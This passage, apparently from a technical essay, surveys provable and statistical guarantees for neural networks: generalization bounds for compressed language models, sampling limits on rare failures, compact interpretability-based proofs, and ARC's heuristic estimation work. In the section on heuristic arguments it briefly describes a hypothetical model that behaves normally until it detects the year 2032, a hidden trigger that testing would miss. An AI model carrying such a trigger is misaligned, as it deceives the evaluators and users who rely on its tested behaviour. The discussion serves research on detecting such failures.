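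If every block of a model and its copy were 1-Lipschitz, the errors in Andric's theorem would add up. Transformers make this difficult because each block adds its result to its input. Even if g is 1-Lipschitz, x + g(x) can double a difference, and 22 such blocks could magnify it about four million times. Averaging the two terms instead of adding them keeps the constant at 1. But a 1-Lipschitz network can't return 0 and 1 on two inputs 0.1 apart, even if those are the correct answers.

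*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026) builds algebraic rules into a network. The network receives a word such as *aba* and draws a closed loop on a surface. On a torus, the surface of a doughnut, *a* means going in one of the two directions around it and *b* means going in the other. A separate small network draws the loop for each letter, and a fixed operation joins the loops end to end. The loop for two joined words is therefore always the first word's loop followed by the second's, for words of any length and any setting of the weights.

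Some words should also be interchangeable. On the torus, the loops for *ab* and *ba* can be deformed into each other. On a Klein bottle, a surface with a twist, going around *b*, then *a*, then *b* backwards can be deformed into going around *a* backwards. The architecture requires each letter's loop to wind around the surface in the right way, and it learns the deformation. Sargsyan proves that softmax attention can't satisfy both kinds of rule, because its output for one part of a word depends on the other parts. The proofs are machine-checked in Cubical Agda. In experiments, the networks designed this way did 2 to 10 times better than the alternatives.

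In return, the designer gives up some freedom. A letter's loop can't adapt to the letters around it, and a badly drawn loop for *a* appears in every word that contains *a*.

Defenders of architectural guarantees can therefore reply that these theorems need not be trivial, because the designer decides what they guarantee. A built-in property can even determine what training produces. In the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, training on the input (1, 1) with output 2 did not determine the prediction on (1, 0). If the designer knows that the two inputs should count equally, the designer can use a single weight, w(x₁ + x₂). Fitting the training example then requires w = 1, so the trained model predicts 1 on (1, 0) whatever the starting weight. Proving this requires both the convergence theorem and the symmetry.

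The reply works only for properties the designer knows. If the correct output on (1, 0) is really 0.3, the single-weight model can't fit both examples, however long it trains. For many tasks, nobody can write down the important property. A pathologist can state in advance that padding shouldn't affect a diagnosis, but nobody has a formula for which slides contain a tumor, which is why people train a network to find them.

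## Statistical guarantees for a trained network

Statistical learning theory requires only labeled examples, not a formal definition of the task. A pathologist can label slides, for instance, without having a formula for tumors. The theory treats the learned function as a black box and bounds its error rate on new inputs, with a stated probability that the bound holds. On this view, formal statements about very large learned functions already exist, and anyone with a good test set can produce one.

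### What 10,000 fresh examples establish

Suppose a classifier gets 3% of 10,000 test examples wrong. The examples are independent draws from some distribution, and nobody used them in training. Let R be the true error, the probability that the classifier is wrong on a new draw, and let R̂ be its error on the n test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, R exceeds R̂ by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 0.01 and solving for t gives, with 99% confidence,

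R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/0.01)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 the square root is about 0.015, so the true error is below about 4.5%.

This formula is the same for any network, regardless of how many weights it has, which optimizer trained it, or how precise its arithmetic is. The 99% refers to the draw of the test set. If many people each drew their own test set, at most about 1% of them would get a false bound.

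An exact calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the largest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes or fewer would still have probability 0.01. For 300 mistakes in 10,000, this rate is about 3.4%, and no valid bound based only on the number of mistakes can be tighter.

The examples must be fresh, though. Suppose someone tests 100 networks and keeps the one with the best score. The probability that at least one of the 100 bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so keeping that sum to 0.01 means allowing each bound a failure probability of only 0.0001. This raises the margin from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. In general, choosing among M networks adds ln M to the numerator inside the square root.

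### Why counting parameters fails

Training also chooses a network by its score, but it uses the score on the training data and chooses from a far larger set. ResNet50, an image classifier, has 25.6 million weights. At 32 bits each, they have 2 to the power of 819 million possible settings, so ln M is about 568 million. With the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard image collection, the square root in the bound is about 15. The bound therefore limits the true error to the training error plus 1,500 percentage points, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 100%.

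Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. Counting the possible networks more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Large architectures include networks that memorize their training data, as the modular-addition network did when it fitted random labels, and a bound that treats all networks alike has to allow for those.

### Paying for the length of a description

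The way out is to treat some networks differently from others. Before seeing the data, we give each network h a prior probability P(h), with a total of at most 1. We then let the bound for h fail with probability δP(h), so the total probability of failure is at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality now gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

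Here R̂(h) is the average loss on the n training examples, and Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for error rates. Because the inequality holds for every h, it applies to the trained network regardless of the training method.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses compression to define a useful prior, giving more probability to networks that fit in a smaller file. Apart from a small correction, ln(1/P(h)) is 0.69 times the file's length in bits. If a network compresses to 1,000 bits and was trained on a million examples, its true error is at most about 1.9 percentage points above its training error. At a million bits the margin is 59 points, and beyond about 2.9 bits per training example the bound is vacuous. We must fix the file format in advance, since otherwise we could assign a one-bit code to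 whichever network training produced.

PAC-Bayes theory extends this argument to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q, and slightly enlarges the term in δ. If P is uniform over 2³⁰ networks and Q is uniform over 2²⁰ of them, the divergence is 10·ln 2, which corresponds to a 10-bit description instead of the 30 bits needed to specify a single network. A broad region of good weights has a shorter description because we don't have to specify a point in it. But the guarantee covers only the average over Q, not any single network.

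*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applies the same idea to prompts. The network stays fixed, and the prior for a prompt is the probability that a language model would write it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash classified online comments with the prompt "Is this hate speech?", the error on test data was 11.2%, and the bound was 46.8% with 90% confidence. A much longer prompt, produced by optimizing accuracy alone, had a lower training error. But it was much less probable under the prior, and its bound with the same number of examples would be about 95%.

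### Bounds for compressed language models

Language models usually have a different loss, −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This loss has no upper limit, so Δ would be infinite. The usual remedy is to mix a small amount of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the uniform distribution has weight α, every token has probability at least α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α).

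Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. Earlier work therefore treated whole documents as the examples. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, researchers had to compress GPT-2 models so much that the models wrote ungrammatical text in order to get a bound better than random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues instead use an inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it, so the sample size becomes the number of tokens.

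The bounds cover LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion weights, rounded to between 2 and 4 bits each, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the largest model takes 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits per token. If Δ is about 18 bits, the margin is about 3.6 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 15 bits per token, so the bound is meaningful for a model that writes good text.

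However, the bound is unusual in that it doesn't cover new contexts. It averages over the contexts in the dataset and considers what would happen if each next token were drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different words can follow most contexts, so a model can't do well just by memorizing the one that appeared in the dataset. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that the quantity matters, but the theorem still doesn't cover new contexts.

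Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They measure loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. Their example has a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, so the length of the description, C, is about 1/9 nat per token:

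| Part of the margin | Formula | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Description length times the loss of random guessing | C·ln V | 1.22 |
| Cost of mixing in uniform guesses | √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Extra loss from rounding the weights | Measured | 0.10 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | Σ√C, with Σ about 0.1 | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats, so a model with a training loss of 2 has a true loss of at most 3.8, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 is like choosing among 45. The first term stays the same as models grow if the number of tokens grows in proportion and each weight keeps the same number of bits. But Finzi and colleagues found that the losses of larger models vary less and that rounding their weights does less harm, so the bound improves with size. The bound applies to the rounded model with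 uniform guesses mixed in, not to the original model.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

If somebody else has already trained a base model, a description of the final model only has to record what further training changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this idea to training on tasks that a program can grade, such as math problems with known answers. They first train the language model Qwen3.5-4B in the usual way, with an add-on that has too many weights for a useful bound. They then train a second add-on to imitate the result, using only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values.

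A language model's answers are random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Zhu and colleagues generate the random numbers separately, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the weights. Once the prompt, the weights and those numbers are known, so is the answer, and the compression argument applies. Their formula gives these margins at 95% confidence:

| Task | Training prompts | Description in bits | Margin in percentage points |
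|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.4 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, depending on the task, so the bound shows without a test set that training taught the model something that carries over to new prompts. The compressed model keeps 84–97% of the accuracy of the larger model it imitates, but the bound doesn't cover that figure.

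New prompts must come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The prior depends on the base model, so the base model must also be independent of the training prompts. That independence is hard to confirm, because the general-knowledge prompts include public exam collections such as MMLU, which Qwen's developers may have used to train the base model.

A fresh test set would give a tighter bound for less work. With 4,096 new prompts and one answer to each, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.9 points. Bounds from training data are more useful when there are no examples to spare, or when the goal is to explain why a network generalizes. One explanation, from the compression bounds, is that training found a function whose description is short relative to the amount of data.

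### Bounds for unmodified networks

People usually deploy the original network, not a compressed copy. Bazinet and colleagues relate the errors of the two. If the original is wrong on an input, either the copy is also wrong or the two disagree. So the original's error rate is at most the copy's error rate plus their rate of disagreement, and we can estimate disagreement without labels.

ResNet18 gets 5.84% of test images wrong on CIFAR-10. With a compressed network as the second one, the bound on its error rate was 35.1% at 99% confidence. The best bound, 17.4%, came from training the second network on a random part of the training data and testing it on the rest, so it depends on an ordinary held-out test. The method also needs extra images, about 9,000 in this case, to measure how often the two networks disagree. Anyone with labels for those images could test ResNet18 on them directly and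 get a bound of about 6.5%.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, leave the language model unchanged and describe its internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. They find out which features the model uses on 6,250 calibration sequences, then measure losses on another 70,000. The penalty depends on the number of ways to choose that set of features from the dictionary. With 95% confidence, they report these bounds in bits per token:

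| Model | Features used | Measured loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24,399 of 24,576 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 16,001 of 16,384 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The measured loss is for the model with the autoencoder inserted. Both bounds are better than random guessing, though GPT-2 Small's is better by less than one bit. With only about 1,000 calibration sequences, that bound rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous.

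Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound for the unmodified model. On the same 70,000 sequences, Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 0.08 bits to GPT-2 Small's loss, while their penalty for the choice of features is about 7 bits. They defend their own, longer argument as a structural explanation of why the model generalizes.

That explanation has little support in the numbers. GPT-2 Small uses more than 99% of the dictionary, so its feature set is hardly sparse. And most of the penalty comes from a loose estimate of the number of possible feature sets. Choosing 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing 177 to drop, so an exact count lowers the penalty to about 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3.

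Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report error bounds for 30 ImageNet classifiers, computed mainly from the training set. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error a term that depends on how the training images are spread over them. ResNet50 has a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 23.9%, and its bound is between 39.6% and 49.8%, depending on how they place the regions. For the tightest bound, they use a separate set of validation images to place the regions.

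The theorem can't be correct for networks trained on the same data, however. With randomly placed regions, the added term is 36.65 points for all 30 networks. A network that memorized every training image and got every new image wrong would have zero training error, so the theorem would put its true error below 37%, when it is 100%. The proof fixes the trained network and then treats the training images as if they were still independent draws, but the network depends on those images. All 30 classifiers have test errors below their bounds, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, Bazinet and colleagues computed a version of this bound for ResNet18 and got 90.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

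### Learning theory in Lean

In a proof assistant, that step would have required an explicit assumption of independence. Researchers have begun to formalize the theory behind generalization bounds. *AI4SLT* recounts that Sonoda and colleagues (2025) used Lean to prove bounds based on Rademacher complexity. To measure this for a class of functions, we give each of n inputs a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the function f in the class that matches the labels σᵢ best, and average the result over all tosses:

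average over σ of the largest value of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ).

A class of functions with low complexity can't fit random labels, so if one of its functions fits the real labels, the fit probably reflects a real pattern. The true loss of every function in the class is at most its training loss, plus twice the complexity of the class of losses, plus a small confidence term. If the class can fit any labels, its complexity is as high as possible and the bound is vacuous. Bounds based on parameter counting have the same problem.

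*AI4SLT* criticizes this approach for measuring the whole class at once, which gives loose bounds. Its own formalization concerns empirical processes, the differences between sample averages and true averages for all functions in a class together. It looks only at functions within some distance of the best one. To handle infinitely many functions, it covers them with N(ε) balls of radius ε, so that one function can stand for all the others in its ball. Dudley's theorem combines the covers at every scale and bounds the typical largest difference by a constant times

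(1/√n)·∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε.

The project has about 30,000 lines of Lean and took about 500 hours of supervised work. Humans planned the proofs, and Claude Code wrote them. Some steps, such as extending an inequality from very smooth functions to all the functions it must cover, were long because textbooks skip them.

The finished theory gives sharp error rates for linear regression and for a version that limits the total size of the weights, but *AI4SLT* doesn't apply it to neural networks. The numerical bounds for language models still depend on informal proofs and on ordinary programs that measure losses and file sizes.

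### Averages and rare failures

All these guarantees apply to the average error over one distribution. A classifier with 3% error on tissue slides could be wrong on every slide from a hospital that supplies 3% of them. A hospital that wants a guarantee for its own patients needs to test the classifier on its own slides. The speech-recognition models that differed only in their seeds would have received nearly the same guarantee, although some did much worse than others on another collection of recordings. An attacker can also search for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the average error doesn't limit how often such a search succeeds.

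Even on the right distribution, ruling out rare failures takes many samples. If a system fails with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.01 gives p ≈ 4.6/n, so after n trials without a failure, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4.6/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
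| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion |

Higher confidence requires relatively few additional trials, since the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 6.9/n. But a single failure in the last row raises the number of trials required to about 6.6 billion.

Compression bounds need even more data. With no failures in training, the same argument gives p ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. The shortest description in Zhu and colleagues' experiments is 3,426 bits, which makes the numerator about 2,380 instead of 4.6, so ruling out the same failure rate takes about 500 times as many examples.

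Ten thousand copies of a model, each producing one response per second, would produce 4.6 billion responses in a little over five days. Checking them is harder than generating them, unless a program can reliably recognize a failure. This is one reason some researchers try to use a network's weights to estimate the probability of rare outputs instead of waiting for them to appear.

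## Explanations and estimates in place of full proofs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights to find out how it works, as they did for the network that adds modulo 23. Their explanations are usually informal, but some researchers use them to shorten proofs about trained networks, and others use them to make estimates without proofs.

### Shorter proofs for a network that finds the maximum

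Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether an explanation can shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different seed, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no other hidden layers. On average, the transformers get 99.92% of all inputs right.

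The transformers all find the answer in much the same way. The head gives each number a weight that is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, then raises each number's score in proportion to its weight. On the input (10, 52, 20, 51), 52 gets about 77% of the weight and 51 about 23%, so 52 gets the highest score. The input (51, 51, 51, 52) is harder because the three 51s together get 47%.

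A proof here gives a lower bound on one transformer's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates accuracy, and a record of that calculation for one set of weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

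The simplest proof runs the transformer on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the input makes the proof at least 64 times longer. A shorter proof relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that if the transformer is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original one. Each simpler input keeps the original's largest and last numbers and fills the other places with copies of these and at most one other number from the original. A still shorter proof relies on small numbers getting little attention. It groups all the numbers far enough below the largest and assumes the worst case for the whole group.

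| What the proof uses | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the network | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also, that larger numbers get more attention | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

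The third column shows how many free parameters are still needed to describe the network's behavior, given the proof's assumptions about its structure.

The averaging trick shows how an explanation can improve a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, y and −y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is always tiny. If we bound the terms separately, we get a lower bound of about −10, because the first could be 0 and the second about −10. If we first move the average of the second term over z into the first, the two y's cancel and the lower bound is close to 0, which is correct. The trick helps only if we know that z hardly matters, and Gross and colleagues learned this kind of fact by studying the weights.

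They also found that more accurate explanations give tighter bounds. Some proofs assume that a single pattern accounts for nearly all the attention scores. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for transformers in which that pattern was more dominant.

### Structureless errors

The attention scores come from a 64 × 64 table, the product of four smaller matrices. The main pattern in this table is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that pattern changes the scores very little. To shorten the proof further, we could keep only the main pattern in each of the four matrices, which avoids multiplying them out in full.

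However, the proof must then allow for the worst way the four small remainders could combine. Gross and colleagues found that this worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound trivial. They call such errors structureless because the remainders look like noise, with no known pattern to explain why they don't build up.

A simpler sum has the same problem. If we add 10,000 errors, each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 1. A proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for a total as large as 100. We could compute the actual total, but we were trying to avoid that long calculation.

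Errors in Andric's certificates for TinyLlama grew for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. They suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic one about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made such estimates its main line of research.

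### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians trust some arguments that aren't proofs. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a simple argument convinces most mathematicians that there are. About one in ln n numbers near n is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², and the sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite.

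An argument like this can fail. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. Once we include that fact, the estimate is right. ARC claims only that when a heuristic argument fails, a better argument accounts for the failure.

From this point of view, proof is too strict a standard because it must rule out coincidences that nobody expects. Sampling isn't strict enough, since it can miss behavior that none of the samples trigger. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests set in earlier years would never reveal this, but examining the model's weights might.

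Knowing a network's structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, but seeing one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

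### The matching sampling principle

In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), researchers turned this view into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture that takes two inputs, c and x. For weights θ and a given c, we want the average of M_θ(c, x) over random x. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and all weights θ have an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

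1. G takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random c, the squared error of G(θ, π, c, ε) is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x.
3. G is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The first two conditions match what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and its expected squared error is the variance divided by 10,000.

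Without the input c, called the context, there would be only one average to estimate, so the explanation π could simply contain the answer and G could copy it. With a 100-bit context there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the weights. The explanation is also fixed before c is drawn, so to do well on random contexts it has to contain something useful about how the network works.

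The condition can't require accuracy for every context c, though. If c were a computer program that the network ran on x, G would have to be accurate for every possible program, without any advice about the one in c.

A circuit with three random input bits shows what π might contain. The circuit computes (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃). Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so if we treat the brackets as independent, the circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both brackets use x₂. If π includes this fact, G can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

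Some facts have no such explanation. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits depends only on the first 10 and, by chance, outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. π can list the bits that matter, and G can use its time to check the combinations. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%.

### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC proposes a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Let T be a training program that turns a seed s into weights T(s). ARC conjectures that for every T there is a program E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant times as long as T. The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts.

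This conjecture implies that no training program, whatever its data or optimizer, can give a network any structure that is much harder to explain than it was to create. Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole run and record each piece of structure as it forms.

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC points out that analyzing the weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. This is a good reason to watch the training run instead of studying only the finished weights.

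Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, separates the plan into two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, but gradient descent finds far more complex ones.

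### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's researchers have started with untrained networks, since random weights have little structure to explain. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, consider networks in which every layer has n neurons and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution. Their algorithm uses the weights of one such network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through it.

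The method, cumulant propagation, tracks how the inputs' distribution changes from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) and the inputs are independent and standard normal, then 3x₁ + 4x₂ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The neuron's average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

In deeper layers the distribution is no longer normal, so the algorithm describes it with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the actual distribution departs from one. The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the inputs and repeats two steps:

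- At each weight matrix, it computes the new cumulants from the old ones, which is ordinary algebra.
- At each activation function, it approximates the function by polynomials and uses these to update the cumulants, leaving out those above some order K.

In a wide network, two different neurons are only weakly correlated, so the terms left out are small. A neuron's correlation with itself doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm has to treat terms that repeat a neuron more carefully. With this treatment, the squared error falls like 1/n^K as the width n grows. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the error no longer fell with width.

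Two theorems cover networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activations. Sampling and the basic algorithm both achieve a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². When ε² is at most of order 1/n², a faster version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling. Both theorems average the error over random weights, so the error for an individual network may be larger.

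In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order four.

Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that a four-layer network's output neuron would cross a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, the algorithm had a typical error under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event.

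Estimating without sampling works much less well in deep networks. ARC launched a public contest in 2026 to find better methods, and expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. The first scored phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, methods that ran inputs through the network did best. An estimate based only on means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling, and more computation didn't help. The gain from the organizers' third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. Some contestants still used such calculations as an aid, for example to decide which neurons needed sampling.

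The survey doesn't settle which approach is best, because the leading contestants hadn't explained their methods, and their errors were about a hundred times smaller than the best published ones. The second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation beat sampling.

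### A trained network with 432 weights

Trained networks are harder, even when they are tiny. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The models that its researchers have studied longest read a sequence of numbers and return the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks, which apply the same weights to each number in turn:

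h ← ReLU(A·h + b·x), and after the last number, scores = C·h.

Here h is a list of hidden values that starts at zero. The smallest model reads two numbers and has 10 weights. It works almost like this hand-made version:

```
h₁, h₂ ← ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x), ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)
scores  = h₁ − h₂, h₂ − h₁
```

On the input (3, 1), the hidden values go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the model correctly picks the second position. For any inputs x₀ and x₁, the scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so this version is always right. In the trained model, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ differ in size by about 1 part in 2,048 in some regions. From this, ARC's researchers deduced that the model errs on about one in 13,000 inputs, which agrees with its measured error rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

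They also ask whether such an explanation is complete, by measuring in bits the surprising facts it leaves unexplained or relies on. For example, checking that two coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits. The explanation of the smallest model totals about 40 bits. They consider a model fully understood if this total does not exceed the bits of selection that training used to find the weights, and they think 40 plausibly meets that standard.

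| Numbers read | Weights | Accuracy | What ARC's researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full understanding; far more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Probably full understanding; roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial understanding; no adequate estimate of accuracy |

In the 432-weight model they found a pair of neurons that keeps track of the largest number so far. The pair works approximately like this:

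```
a, b ← ReLU(a + b), ReLU(x − a − b)
```

On the inputs 2, 5 and 3, the pair (a, b) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 0). So a + b is the largest number so far, and b is how much the latest number raised it. Three more neurons use this pair, and two of them compute the largest number with one recent input left out. ARC's researchers used the same idea to design a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and nobody had matched them to parts of the design. The approximations also introduce errors that the explanation doesn't account for.

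ARC has challenged others to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Later in 2026, in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone". A commenter there claimed to have computed the 432-weight model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private and the comment doesn't compare the method's compute use with sampling's. ARC's researchers have also made progress on wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. But ARC acknowledged in 2026 that it doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial case of turning learned structure into advice for an estimator.

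### An undefined word

Plain sampling already meets the first two conditions of the matching sampling principle, apart from random variation in the samples. Everything the principle adds therefore depends on what "mechanistic" means, and ARC has no formal definition of the term.

As a working rule, its researchers instead never assume that behavior they haven't examined resembles behavior they have. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its prediction only for those 100 inputs, so its estimate becomes 100/2ⁿ. If the network always returns 1, the explanation should give the reason.

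The rule leaves room for judgment. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* leave one set of prizes to ARC's discretion and discourage heavy reliance on sampling or finely tuned constants. Nobody can prove or refute the general principle until the word is defined.

Particular cases don't have this problem. The theorem that cumulant propagation beats sampling by a factor of n is precise whether or not we call the method mechanistic. The challenge to match sampling on the 432-weight model is also precise, except for the word "mechanistic".

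### Estimates that can be wrong

A more serious objection is that an estimate has no worst-case guarantee. In the example with three conditions, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is right only if they are independent. If the same hidden cause triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. ARC answers that a shared cause is structure, so an adequate explanation would include it. But the user of an estimate needs to know whether the explanation is adequate.

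Even a proof of the principle wouldn't ensure good estimates of rare events. Suppose a failure has probability one in a million and ε = 0.01. The variance is then about 10⁻⁶, so the condition allows a typical error of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the probability itself. An estimator that always returned zero would meet the condition. ARC's researchers expect an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. This hope goes beyond the principle, and the results on rare events so far support it only for random networks.

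The estimator may also have to rely on an explanation it can't easily check. Suppose a training program tries many sets of weights and keeps the one whose average output happens to be highest. The explaining program can detect and report this, but the estimator has no quick way to check the report, so these explanations are not certificates. Requiring explanations that the estimator can check would multiply its running time by roughly the number of weights. ARC's researchers reply that checking is unnecessary because "train and explain" already requires accuracy on average over training runs. That is reasonable for someone who trains many networks, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for a single run with an unlucky seed.

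Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that complete explanations of realistic networks make sense. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. An explanation of the model has to leave some such facts unexplained. But it would be useless if it could also leave "the model behaves well when asked to" unexplained, as a fact about the data. Matolcsi sees no clear way to separate the facts that can be left unexplained from those that can't.

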